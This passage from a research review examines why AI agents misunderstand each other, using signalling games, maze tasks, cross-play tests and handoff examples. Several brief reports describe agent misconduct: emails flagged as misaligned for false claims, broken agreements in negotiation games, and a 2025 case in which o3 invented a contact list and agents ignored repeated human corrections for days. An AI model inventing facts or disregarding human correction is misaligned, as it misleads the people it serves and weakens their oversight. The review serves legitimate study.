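| Losing track of commitments | An agent agrees to a plan and then orders something else. | A language model used as a judge found broken agreements in 41.7% of overdrawn rounds. |

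Yao and colleagues report that 83.3% of the rounds after an overdraw had a positive score, and suggest that agents learn from these failures. However, 84.3% of all rounds avoided an overdraw, so the 83.3% figure alone shows little learning. The agents may have learned more than this comparison suggests, because overdraws were more common in games with strong conflict, where the next round was also more likely to fail.

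How the agents changed their orders is a better sign of learning. In games where the projects stayed the same, they repeated their purchases only 0.6% of the time after an overdraw, but 55.1% of the time after other rounds. An overdraw is obvious to both agents, but a plan that earns 70 points when 90 were possible doesn't look like a failure, so they have less reason to discuss it again.

In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers also tried removing the agents' uncertainty about each other's projects by showing both the full list before the conversation began. The first two rows below rely on the judge model.

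| Share of rounds | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had a mistaken picture of each other's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| An agent broke an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Orders exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Agents found the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |

The agents almost stopped misjudging their partners' aims, and overdraws became less common. They still found the best plan no more often than before, so such misjudgments can't be the main reason they missed it. They also repeated unchanged 46.7% of the poor plans they could have improved, up from 23.1%. In a smaller test of 12 games, the agents could also see each other's rewards and found the best plan in 64.6% of rounds. This suggests that knowing the partner's rewards helps, but the sample is too small to be sure.

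Changing partners sometimes helped agents abandon a poor plan. When two copies of Qwen with fully compatible goals had settled on a poor plan, they repeated it in 31 of 51 cases if both remembered the previous round, but in only 5 of 24 if the researchers had erased one agent's memory.

### Two agents with half a map each

In the maze task from *The Collaboration Gap*, two agents share a goal and have nothing to bargain over. Each receives a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move and have 50 turns. They can use any language or notation.

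The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left at the end. A pair scores 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it gets no closer.

Of the 32 models tested, nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone, even though the lone model also had to combine two incomplete maps. When paired with a copy of itself, OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 0.39, although it could solve mazes alone. GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, even on eight-by-eight and ten-by-ten mazes, so dividing the information doesn't inevitably cause the gap.

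In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 use different coordinate systems. The square to the right of the start is open, and the square below the start is a wall. One copy lists the row first, so it calls the open square (1,2). The other lists the column first, so it uses (1,2) for the wall. The agents don't notice the difference because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), have the same coordinates in both systems.

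The first copy suggests moving right to (1,2). The other copy objects that its map shows a wall there and suggests moving down to (2,1). The first copy can see on its own map that (1,2) is open, but it decides that a wall on either map must count and apologises for its suggestion. It had also mistakenly listed (2,1) as open, although that square was hidden on its map. The two agents therefore reject the open square and agree to move to (2,1), which is actually a wall.

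Both maps show the same maze, so a square can't be open on one and a wall on the other. The contradiction should have made the first copy ask about the coordinates. Instead, it found a reason to accept its partner's report, much as the students may have found a way to make sense of a stranger's messages.

Another pair handled a contradiction better. Grok 3 mini proposed a move, and Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the square was a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed an open path there. Gemini rechecked its map, admitted misreading it, and agreed to the move. This repair worked because the agents could compare the new claim with a written record.

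Disagreements came up in about half of the analysed conversations. They were less common between copies of the same model and between weaker models. A lower rate of disagreement isn't necessarily a good sign, because agents can also avoid disagreement by failing to compare their maps or by accepting whatever their partner reports.

### How a good first message helps

The opening message strongly affected the maze conversations. In one example, o3 began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, then listed every square it could see and asked for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini explained a few symbols and described only the squares next to the start. Together, the two models averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When the weaker model started, o3 tended to copy its looser style.

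Relay inference, the proposed remedy, is based on this effect. A strong model starts the conversation with a weak one, and after the first exchange a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. This closed much of the gap for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strong model sees only half the map when it writes its first message, so it can't give the weak models the solution. When two weak models started the conversation instead, bringing in the strong model helped less the later it joined.

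They also scored conversations on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and combined them. Across 53 pairings, this score correlated with success at 0.69. Stronger models do more of these things, which explains part of the correlation, but it remained when the researchers controlled for model strength. The relay experiment is better evidence that a clear opening causes better results.

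### Two agents that each wait for the other

A short exchange in *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) shows that asking questions isn't always enough. Alice knows only the order of five shapes, and Bob knows only the colour of each shape. Each has to combine both facts in its own copy of the puzzle.

Bob writes that it knows the colours but not the order, and asks Alice to confirm the order "again: square, triangle, rectangle, circle, pentagon". Alice treats the question as confirmation, thanks Bob for it, and asks for the colour of each shape. By this point, Alice's half of the puzzle is solved and Bob's is not. Bob's colours are correct, so the remaining error must be in the order that Bob asked Alice to check.

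Both agents were polite and asked questions, but neither answered the other. Bob's question was also easy to misread because it included a guess that looked like a statement. In successful conversations, the agents sent everything they knew. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles this way, usually in two turns, so this problem mainly affected weaker models.

### What each repair method needs

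The experiments point to several ways of detecting and correcting a misunderstanding. Each depends on something the players may not have.

| Method | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | A result that is different when players misunderstand each other | Opposite meanings earn full reward, or the players can't tell which part went wrong. |
| Restating the goal | Another way to describe it | The players repeat the same ambiguous words. |
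| Asking questions | A reason for doubt, and a partner who knows the answer | Nobody suspects a problem, or the question is itself misunderstood. |
| Swapping roles | A way to compare how each player responds to a signal | The players see only whether they succeeded. |
| Adding partners | At least three agents that all interact with each other | The new partner meets only one side, or the others no longer adapt. |

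Feedback is the easiest to provide automatically, but more detail isn't always better. Cadet and colleagues varied what the agents learned after each turn. The table shows how many of the 30 puzzles each of the three models solved.

| What each agent learned | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether its own half was right | 47% | 73% | 93% |
| Which of its own positions were wrong | 63% | 87% | 100% |
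| Whether each half was right | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Which positions were wrong in each half | 57% | 37% | 97% |

With only 30 puzzles, small differences could be due to chance. The clearest drop is for Claude 3.5, from 83% to 37%, when it also learned which positions were wrong in both halves. Feedback is only useful if it points to something the agent can check or change, and an agent couldn't see what was in its partner's half.

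**Restating the goal** works best when an agent describes it in a new way that would be wrong if the agent had misunderstood the original. If one copy of Grok 3 had repeated "(1,2)", the other would have agreed, but writing "the square to the right of the start" would have made the mismatch much easier to notice.

Abbaschian discusses a case with far worse consequences, the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife. A captain radioed that the aircraft was now at takeoff, meaning that it had begun to move down the runway, but the controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The controller couldn't see the aircraft through the fog, and the rest of the exchange didn't reveal which meaning the controller had understood. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died. Asking whether the aircraft was moving would have resolved the ambiguity, but repeating "at takeoff" would not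 have.

**Asking questions** is the usual way to repair a misunderstanding in conversation. Abbaschian cites research in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and other work in which they were less likely to do so when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. Questions can't recover an aim the speaker hasn't settled on. In one of Abbaschian's examples, a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis, and the manager says it isn't what was needed but can't explain what was. It takes them two more exchanges to settle on a short summary for a meeting.

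**Swapping roles** lets players see a signal as both sender and receiver. Human players in one version of the Tacit Communication Game swapped after every round. A and B also swapped roles in the game with the light, but it didn't help because each learned only that the round had succeeded. Comparing their responses to a beep would reveal the misunderstanding at once, since A closes the switch and B opens it.

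Knowing the rules of the task would help A too. If A knew that red calls for an open switch, it would notice that it beeps for red but closes the switch when it hears a beep. It could then conclude that B uses the signals differently. A could still succeed with B without changing anything, but it would know not to expect the same code to work with everyone.

Adding partners can expose a private code, but it also makes coordination harder. In the first 100 rounds, groups of three averaged a reward of 0.36, compared with 0.60 for pairs, because each agent had to fit its signals to two others. Cross-play, which tests agents with partners they were not trained with, can show that a code is private, but it doesn't by itself teach the agents a shared one.

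Agents would have less to repair if their designers agreed on a format in advance. Researchers tried to create universal languages for software agents in the 1990s, and companies have recently introduced new standards for agents built on language models. *The Collaboration Gap* points out that no standard can cover every situation and that nobody can force all developers to adopt one. Even if two companies adopt the same standard, they can use its deadline field to mean different dates.

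### Why chains of agents can catch fewer mistakes

These methods become harder to use when a message passes through several agents. Abbaschian divides communication into eight layers, from forming an intention to detecting and correcting mistakes, and identifies eleven ways it can go wrong. Eight of these mainly create a misunderstanding, two mainly make it worse, and the last, repair failure, determines whether anybody notices and corrects it.

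An AI agent can interfere with communication at different points. If it summarises a message, it may remove details that the reader needs to interpret it. If it writes on someone's behalf, it chooses the wording based on assumptions that this person never sees. Abbaschian argues that if it passes messages between two others, nobody in the chain can notice a mistake made earlier.

That last claim is too strong as a general rule. A relaying agent could ask the original speaker a question or pass one back from the recipient, but it needs both the ability to do this and some sign of a problem. In the example of the head of state's letter to the defence ministry, the uncertainty that might have prompted a question is gone by the time the minister reads the summary.

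A simple calculation shows how much detection can matter. Suppose a message passes through four links, each of which introduces a misunderstanding with probability p. The people or agents at that link notice and correct it with probability r. If the links are independent and later mistakes never cancel earlier ones, the message arrives with its meaning intact with probability

(1 − p(1 − r))⁴.

| | Mistakes per link, p | Share corrected, r | Message arrives intact | Corrections visible per link |
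|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who check with each other | 10% | 90% | 96% | 9% |
| Agents that write clearly but never check | 5% | 0% | 81% | 0% |

In this example, which uses invented percentages, the agents make half as many mistakes, but their messages are almost five times as likely to arrive with the wrong meaning. The agents also appear more reliable to anyone who counts corrections, because they make none. The example illustrates Abbaschian's warning that an AI agent can reduce misunderstandings while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

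The taxonomy rests on research about people, and Abbaschian analyses exchanges between two parties rather than whole chains, so the argument about AI agents still needs testing. Abbaschian recommends building confirmation into these systems, including reading a message back to its sender. In a chain, the confirmation should go back to the person who made the request. If the defence ministry told the head of state what it was about to do, the head of state could see that preparations had turned into an order.

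## What these games can and cannot test in AI agents

To test a remedy such as reading a message back to its sender, researchers have to know what the sender meant, and with ordinary messages between agents they often have to guess. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models did business for different owners and emailed each other. A classifier labelled 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, and one person validated the labels. But a false claim can be a lie, a mistake or a misreading of an earlier email, and researchers may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

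A tacit game removes much of this uncertainty. In the TCG, researchers set the goal, decide who sees it and know that the players start without an agreed code. They can also list every path open to the Sender, including those the Sender rejected. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which uses board games to study hints and subtext, similarly argues for using concrete outcomes as an objective measure of subtle communication.

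Researchers have less control over the conventions that a language model brings to a game. The model has learned many human conventions in training, and even the names of the moves can lead it to use them.

### A version with different goals

In the version of the TCG that Buidze and colleagues used, each player has a separate goal square, but both still succeed or fail together. There seems to be no published version in which the players' interests conflict. The following design shows how one could work.

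Both players have circles, and the Receiver's circle can go to any of the eight squares around the edge of the board. Only the Sender can see which of these squares is marked. The Sender scores a point if the Receiver's circle ends up on the marked square. The Receiver scores if it ends up on that same square or on the next one anticlockwise, depending on the condition.

| Condition | Where the Receiver scores | What both players are told | Sender's average score | Receiver's average score |
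|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | The marked square | The truth | 1 | 1 |
| Known conflict | The next square anticlockwise | The truth | ½ | ½ |
| Hidden conflict | The next square anticlockwise | That the Receiver scores on the marked square | 1 | 0 |

The predicted scores apply to players who have already practised with shared goals and can signal any square reliably. Without this practice, a failure caused by the lack of a signalling convention could look like an effect of the conflict. Under hidden conflict, the Sender signals the marked square and the Receiver goes there, so only the Sender scores.

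The outcome is harder to predict when the conflict is known. If the Receiver always went one square back from the signal, the Sender would signal one square further on, and the exaggeration would grow as it did with the sales program. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the Receiver only goes to corners. If the mark is on a corner, the Sender signals that corner and scores. If the mark is in the middle of a side, the Sender can't score and loses nothing by signalling the next corner anticlockwise, where the Receiver scores. A Receiver who sees a corner signalled scores half the time by going there and can't do better. This equilibrium is fragile because it relies on the Sender helping when it has nothing to gain. The players could also end up babbling, which means the signals carry no information, and each would then score only one time in eight.

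Comparing shared goals with known conflict shows how much conflict lowers each player's score, which is half a point. Comparing known with hidden conflict shows the effect of the false belief. The Receiver loses another half point and the Sender gains half a point, so the effect appears in their individual scores but not in their total. If the players instead babble when they know about the conflict, the false belief raises their total from ¼ to 1.

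The instructions and the board look the same under shared goals and hidden conflict, so players should behave the same way in both conditions until they see their scores. Each player should see only their own score, since comparing scores would reveal the conflict. Under hidden conflict, signals that worked during practice now fail for the Receiver. After trying other squares, the Receiver may discover that going one square back works and conclude that the Sender has changed the code. The Receiver's score then recovers, but it still wrongly believes that the Sender shares its goal. Researchers could detect this by asking players what they think their partner wants, preferably in only some of the pairs, because the question hints that the goals may differ.

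A fourth condition, in which players share a goal but are told that they don't, would measure the cost of unfounded distrust.

Published experiments cover parts of this design. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment in which Rubin and colleagues compared people with aligned and conflicting interests and found that partially informative communication developed under conflict. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, the Sender tells the Receiver which of two colours pays the Receiver more. Their interests agree in some rounds and conflict in others, and only the Sender knows the payoffs. The Sender also predicts which colour the Receiver will choose. This prediction can expose a Sender who tells the truth expecting not to be believed. In a grid game from *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the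 Sender wants the Receiver to reach a red apple, while the Receiver wants a green apple but doesn't know where it is.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents household tasks in a simulated home. Some tasks had only a shared goal. In others, each agent also had a private side goal that did not directly conflict with the shared one. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 53.0% of attempts with only a shared goal and 22.2% with side goals, while Gemini-Flash's rates were closer, at 43.9% and 40.7%. Side goals also use up turns and messages, so these differences don't isolate the effect of agents having different goals.

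### What to measure besides the score

The reward alone couldn't reveal the opposite meanings in the game with the red and green lights. Kondylidis and colleagues therefore also recorded "Intent Met", the share of rounds in which the Receiver did what the Sender would have done after the same signal.

The table applies several measures to two pairs in that game, one with a shared code and one with opposite meanings.

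| Measure | Shared code | Opposite meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward after swapping roles | 1 | 1 |
| Intent Met | 100% | 0% |
| Information about the light in one Sender's signals | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the light in both Senders' signals, pooled | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Best average reward for a newcomer who receives signals from both | 1 | 0 |

The rows about information use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a message m reduces uncertainty about something else, x:

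I = Σ p(m, x) · log₂[p(m, x) / (p(m) · p(x))].

Researchers can also measure the mutual information between an agent's promises and its next actions. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* treats a value near zero as a sign of lying. But if an agent had two equally common actions and always did the opposite of what it announced, it would score a full bit. Mutual information shows whether a partner could learn to predict the agent's actions from its messages, not whether the messages are true.

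With more signals, it helps to write out the code. In each of 200 rounds in *From Signals to Structure* (2026), one language model, the Sender, signalled one of eight objects to another. *From Signals to Structure* defines the Sender's "effective codebook" as its most common message for each object in the last 50 rounds. Comparing two agents' codebooks would show where their meanings differ, but both agents would have to play the Sender, and the study kept the roles fixed.

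Tests with unfamiliar partners, or cross-play, should cover both roles too. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents i and j as

J(i, j) = ½ · [J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2)],

where J on the right is the expected score with the roles assigned in that way. If a pair scores 10 one way round and −10 the other, the average is 0, so researchers should report both numbers.

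Asking agents what their partners know is a less reliable measure. Juneja and colleagues emphasise that models can often report a partner's knowledge but can't act on it. On their hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of such questions correctly but completed 6.7% of the tasks. On the standard tasks, however, it answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and completed 39.2% of the tasks. The hard set concentrates on tasks that current models fail, which partly explains the low completion rate there.

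### Agents built for unfamiliar partners

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues developed off-belief learning in 2021 to prevent agents from picking up private conventions. Meta AI explains it with a card game. Alice draws a red or blue card, and Bob guesses its colour. Both win $5 if he is right. Alice can send the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card.

If both players know the same code, sending a number is worth $5. With a stranger, the codes match only half the time, so sending a number is worth $2.50 on average, while showing the card is worth $4. Agents that train together learn to use numbers because they never meet a stranger.

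Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. During training, Bob treats Alice's action as if she had chosen it at random. A random player would send a 1 a third of the time whatever the card, so

P(red | 1) = (½ · ⅓) / (½ · ⅓ + ½ · ⅓) = ½.

Bob learns nothing from the number, even if Alice uses it consistently. The card is informative whatever her reason for showing it, so Alice learns to pay the dollar. Agents trained separately in this way tend to behave compatibly because they start from the same assumption. Designers can then replace the random player with the newly trained agent and repeat the process, adding more complex signals each time.

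The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained together in the ordinary way scored 24.5 out of 25 with their training partners and 15.6 with separately trained ones. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored 24.1 and 23.8, respectively. A later method that encourages more random behaviour during training scored 24.4 with separately trained partners.

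Training an agent to avoid private conventions doesn't teach it the ones people use. Agents trained with off-belief learning scored only 5.2 when paired with a program that follows a written set of human Hanabi conventions. Hayler and colleagues also point out that an agent which treats its partner's past actions as random will ignore any convention the two develop as they play.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small games, including one that resembles the card game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up five points to remove the wall that hides the animal, or end the game and gain one point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point. If Bob doesn't know Alice's code for the light, a guess based on it is worth ½ × 10 −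 ½ × 10 = 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, considered "on" for dog the natural convention. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

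The researchers then gave the agents a shared instruction to avoid any signalling code that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The agents now consistently removed the wall. But in games that gave them time to develop a convention, the same instruction kept them choosing the safe option.

Newer models do much better when they write a program to play for them. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write and test a program that would later play with independently written ones. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents from ordinary joint training averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others, while programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138 with their own partners and 137 with others. In Hanabi, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with a convention-following program. When the model had read the conventions first, its programs scored 20.3, close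 to the 21.1 that the convention-following program scores with a copy of itself.

The models only write the programs that play the games, so the games provide little evidence of how two models would understand each other in conversation. The results do show that agents can coordinate with strangers without an algorithm designed for it, and that a written convention helps when the partner follows it too.

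### Games a model may already know

A model may do well in a published game because its training data included the solution. Articles about the TCG describe the paths people use, so a model could copy a detour into the Receiver's square without working out why the Receiver would understand it.

Chirra and colleagues checked for memorization by asking models about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. The two Claude models named all six, but none of the four models tested could reproduce a layout exactly. A model may still have learned something useful from material it can't recall when asked. The programs also worked well together in two kitchens the researchers had just designed, which is better evidence against memorization. Juneja and colleagues go further by generating new tasks as models improve.

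Another useful check is to change the words but keep the rules the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often. Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices. Researchers could likewise rename the moves or rotate the board in the TCG.

Prior knowledge undermines a claim that a model reasoned its way to a signal. It is less of a problem for predicting whether two particular agents will coordinate, because they will bring the same knowledge to their real work. Chirra and colleagues note that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

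### Whether results from people carry over

Human results are a poor guide to what an artificial agent will find easy. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reviews experiments in which networks developed their own signals. People tend to use short expressions for things they mention often, but the networks used the longest messages the rules allowed, because longer ones were easier for the Receiver to tell apart.

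In the TCG, a language model may miss a signal because it failed to imagine the token's movement, rather than because it failed to consider the Sender's purpose. Human Receivers notice a pause or an unexpected turn because they watch the token move. A model might instead receive the path as a list of squares, where a pause is a repeated entry. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to describe the path before interpreting it.

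Results also depend on how a model takes part. In a hint-and-guess game, Hayler and colleagues found that models choosing each move themselves matched human scores and used the same strategies as people. Programs that models wrote in a single attempt did poorly and relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. So a close match with people may hold for only one way of using a model.

### Small boards and deployed agents

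Hayler and colleagues describe success in their small games as necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world. The kind of failure they saw in these games also appeared in a reduced version of Hanabi, where the player giving a hint and the player receiving it assumed different conventions. This supports using small games to find weaknesses in agents.

Research funders have become wary of such games. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million from the company and several partners for research on the safety of interacting agents. The research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, credits stylised games with important progress but says they "face important limitations". It excludes "toy systems" unless applicants have a credible way of extending the results to agents with tools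 and lasting memories, so the three-condition TCG would not qualify by itself.

The TCG's small board has no files that outlast the conversation, so the game can't test how such a file might support a mistaken belief. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from 2025 in which four agents were organising an event in a shared digital workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

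Still, realistic settings make it harder to find the cause of a failure. *Even More Deception* (2026) gave some agents hidden objectives in Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation. The objectives changed how the agents reasoned but were hard to infer from their public actions. Researchers who had not assigned the objectives could easily have mistaken a conflict of interest for a misunderstanding. A sensible approach is to isolate a failure in a small game and then look for it in a realistic setting where researchers still control the goals.

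### Handoffs between organisations

Handoffs, in which one agent passes work to another, are a good place to look for cross-purpose failures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the agents use a form instead, the empty fields prompt the booking agent to ask for the missing details.

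A form helps when information is missing, but not when both agents see a completed field and read it differently. This is more likely when the agents belong to different organisations, which can't inspect each other's agents and may have different interests. The analysis recommends that organisations agree on what key terms mean and test their agents together in a shared environment, which is a form of cross-play.

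A test order can reveal a misunderstanding only if the agents' readings give different results for it. Suppose the ambiguous deadline field says 12 March, and the supplier's agent reads this as the last day for dispatch while the customer's agent reads it as the last day for arrival. An order that leaves on 8 March and arrives on 10 March satisfies both readings, so the test would miss the difference. An order that leaves on 10 March and arrives on 14 March would expose it, because the order satisfies only the supplier's agent's reading. The testers could also give both agents the same form and ask each what has to happen by the deadline, which comes close to measuring Intent Met.

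Tests also need to check what an agent does with a message that arrived complete. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs in which an unresolved condition stays in the record but agents no longer treat it as a prerequisite. If an order requires a safety certificate before shipping, the next agent may mention the missing certificate in its summary and ship the goods anyway. To test for this, evaluators have to withhold the certificate and check whether the agent waits.
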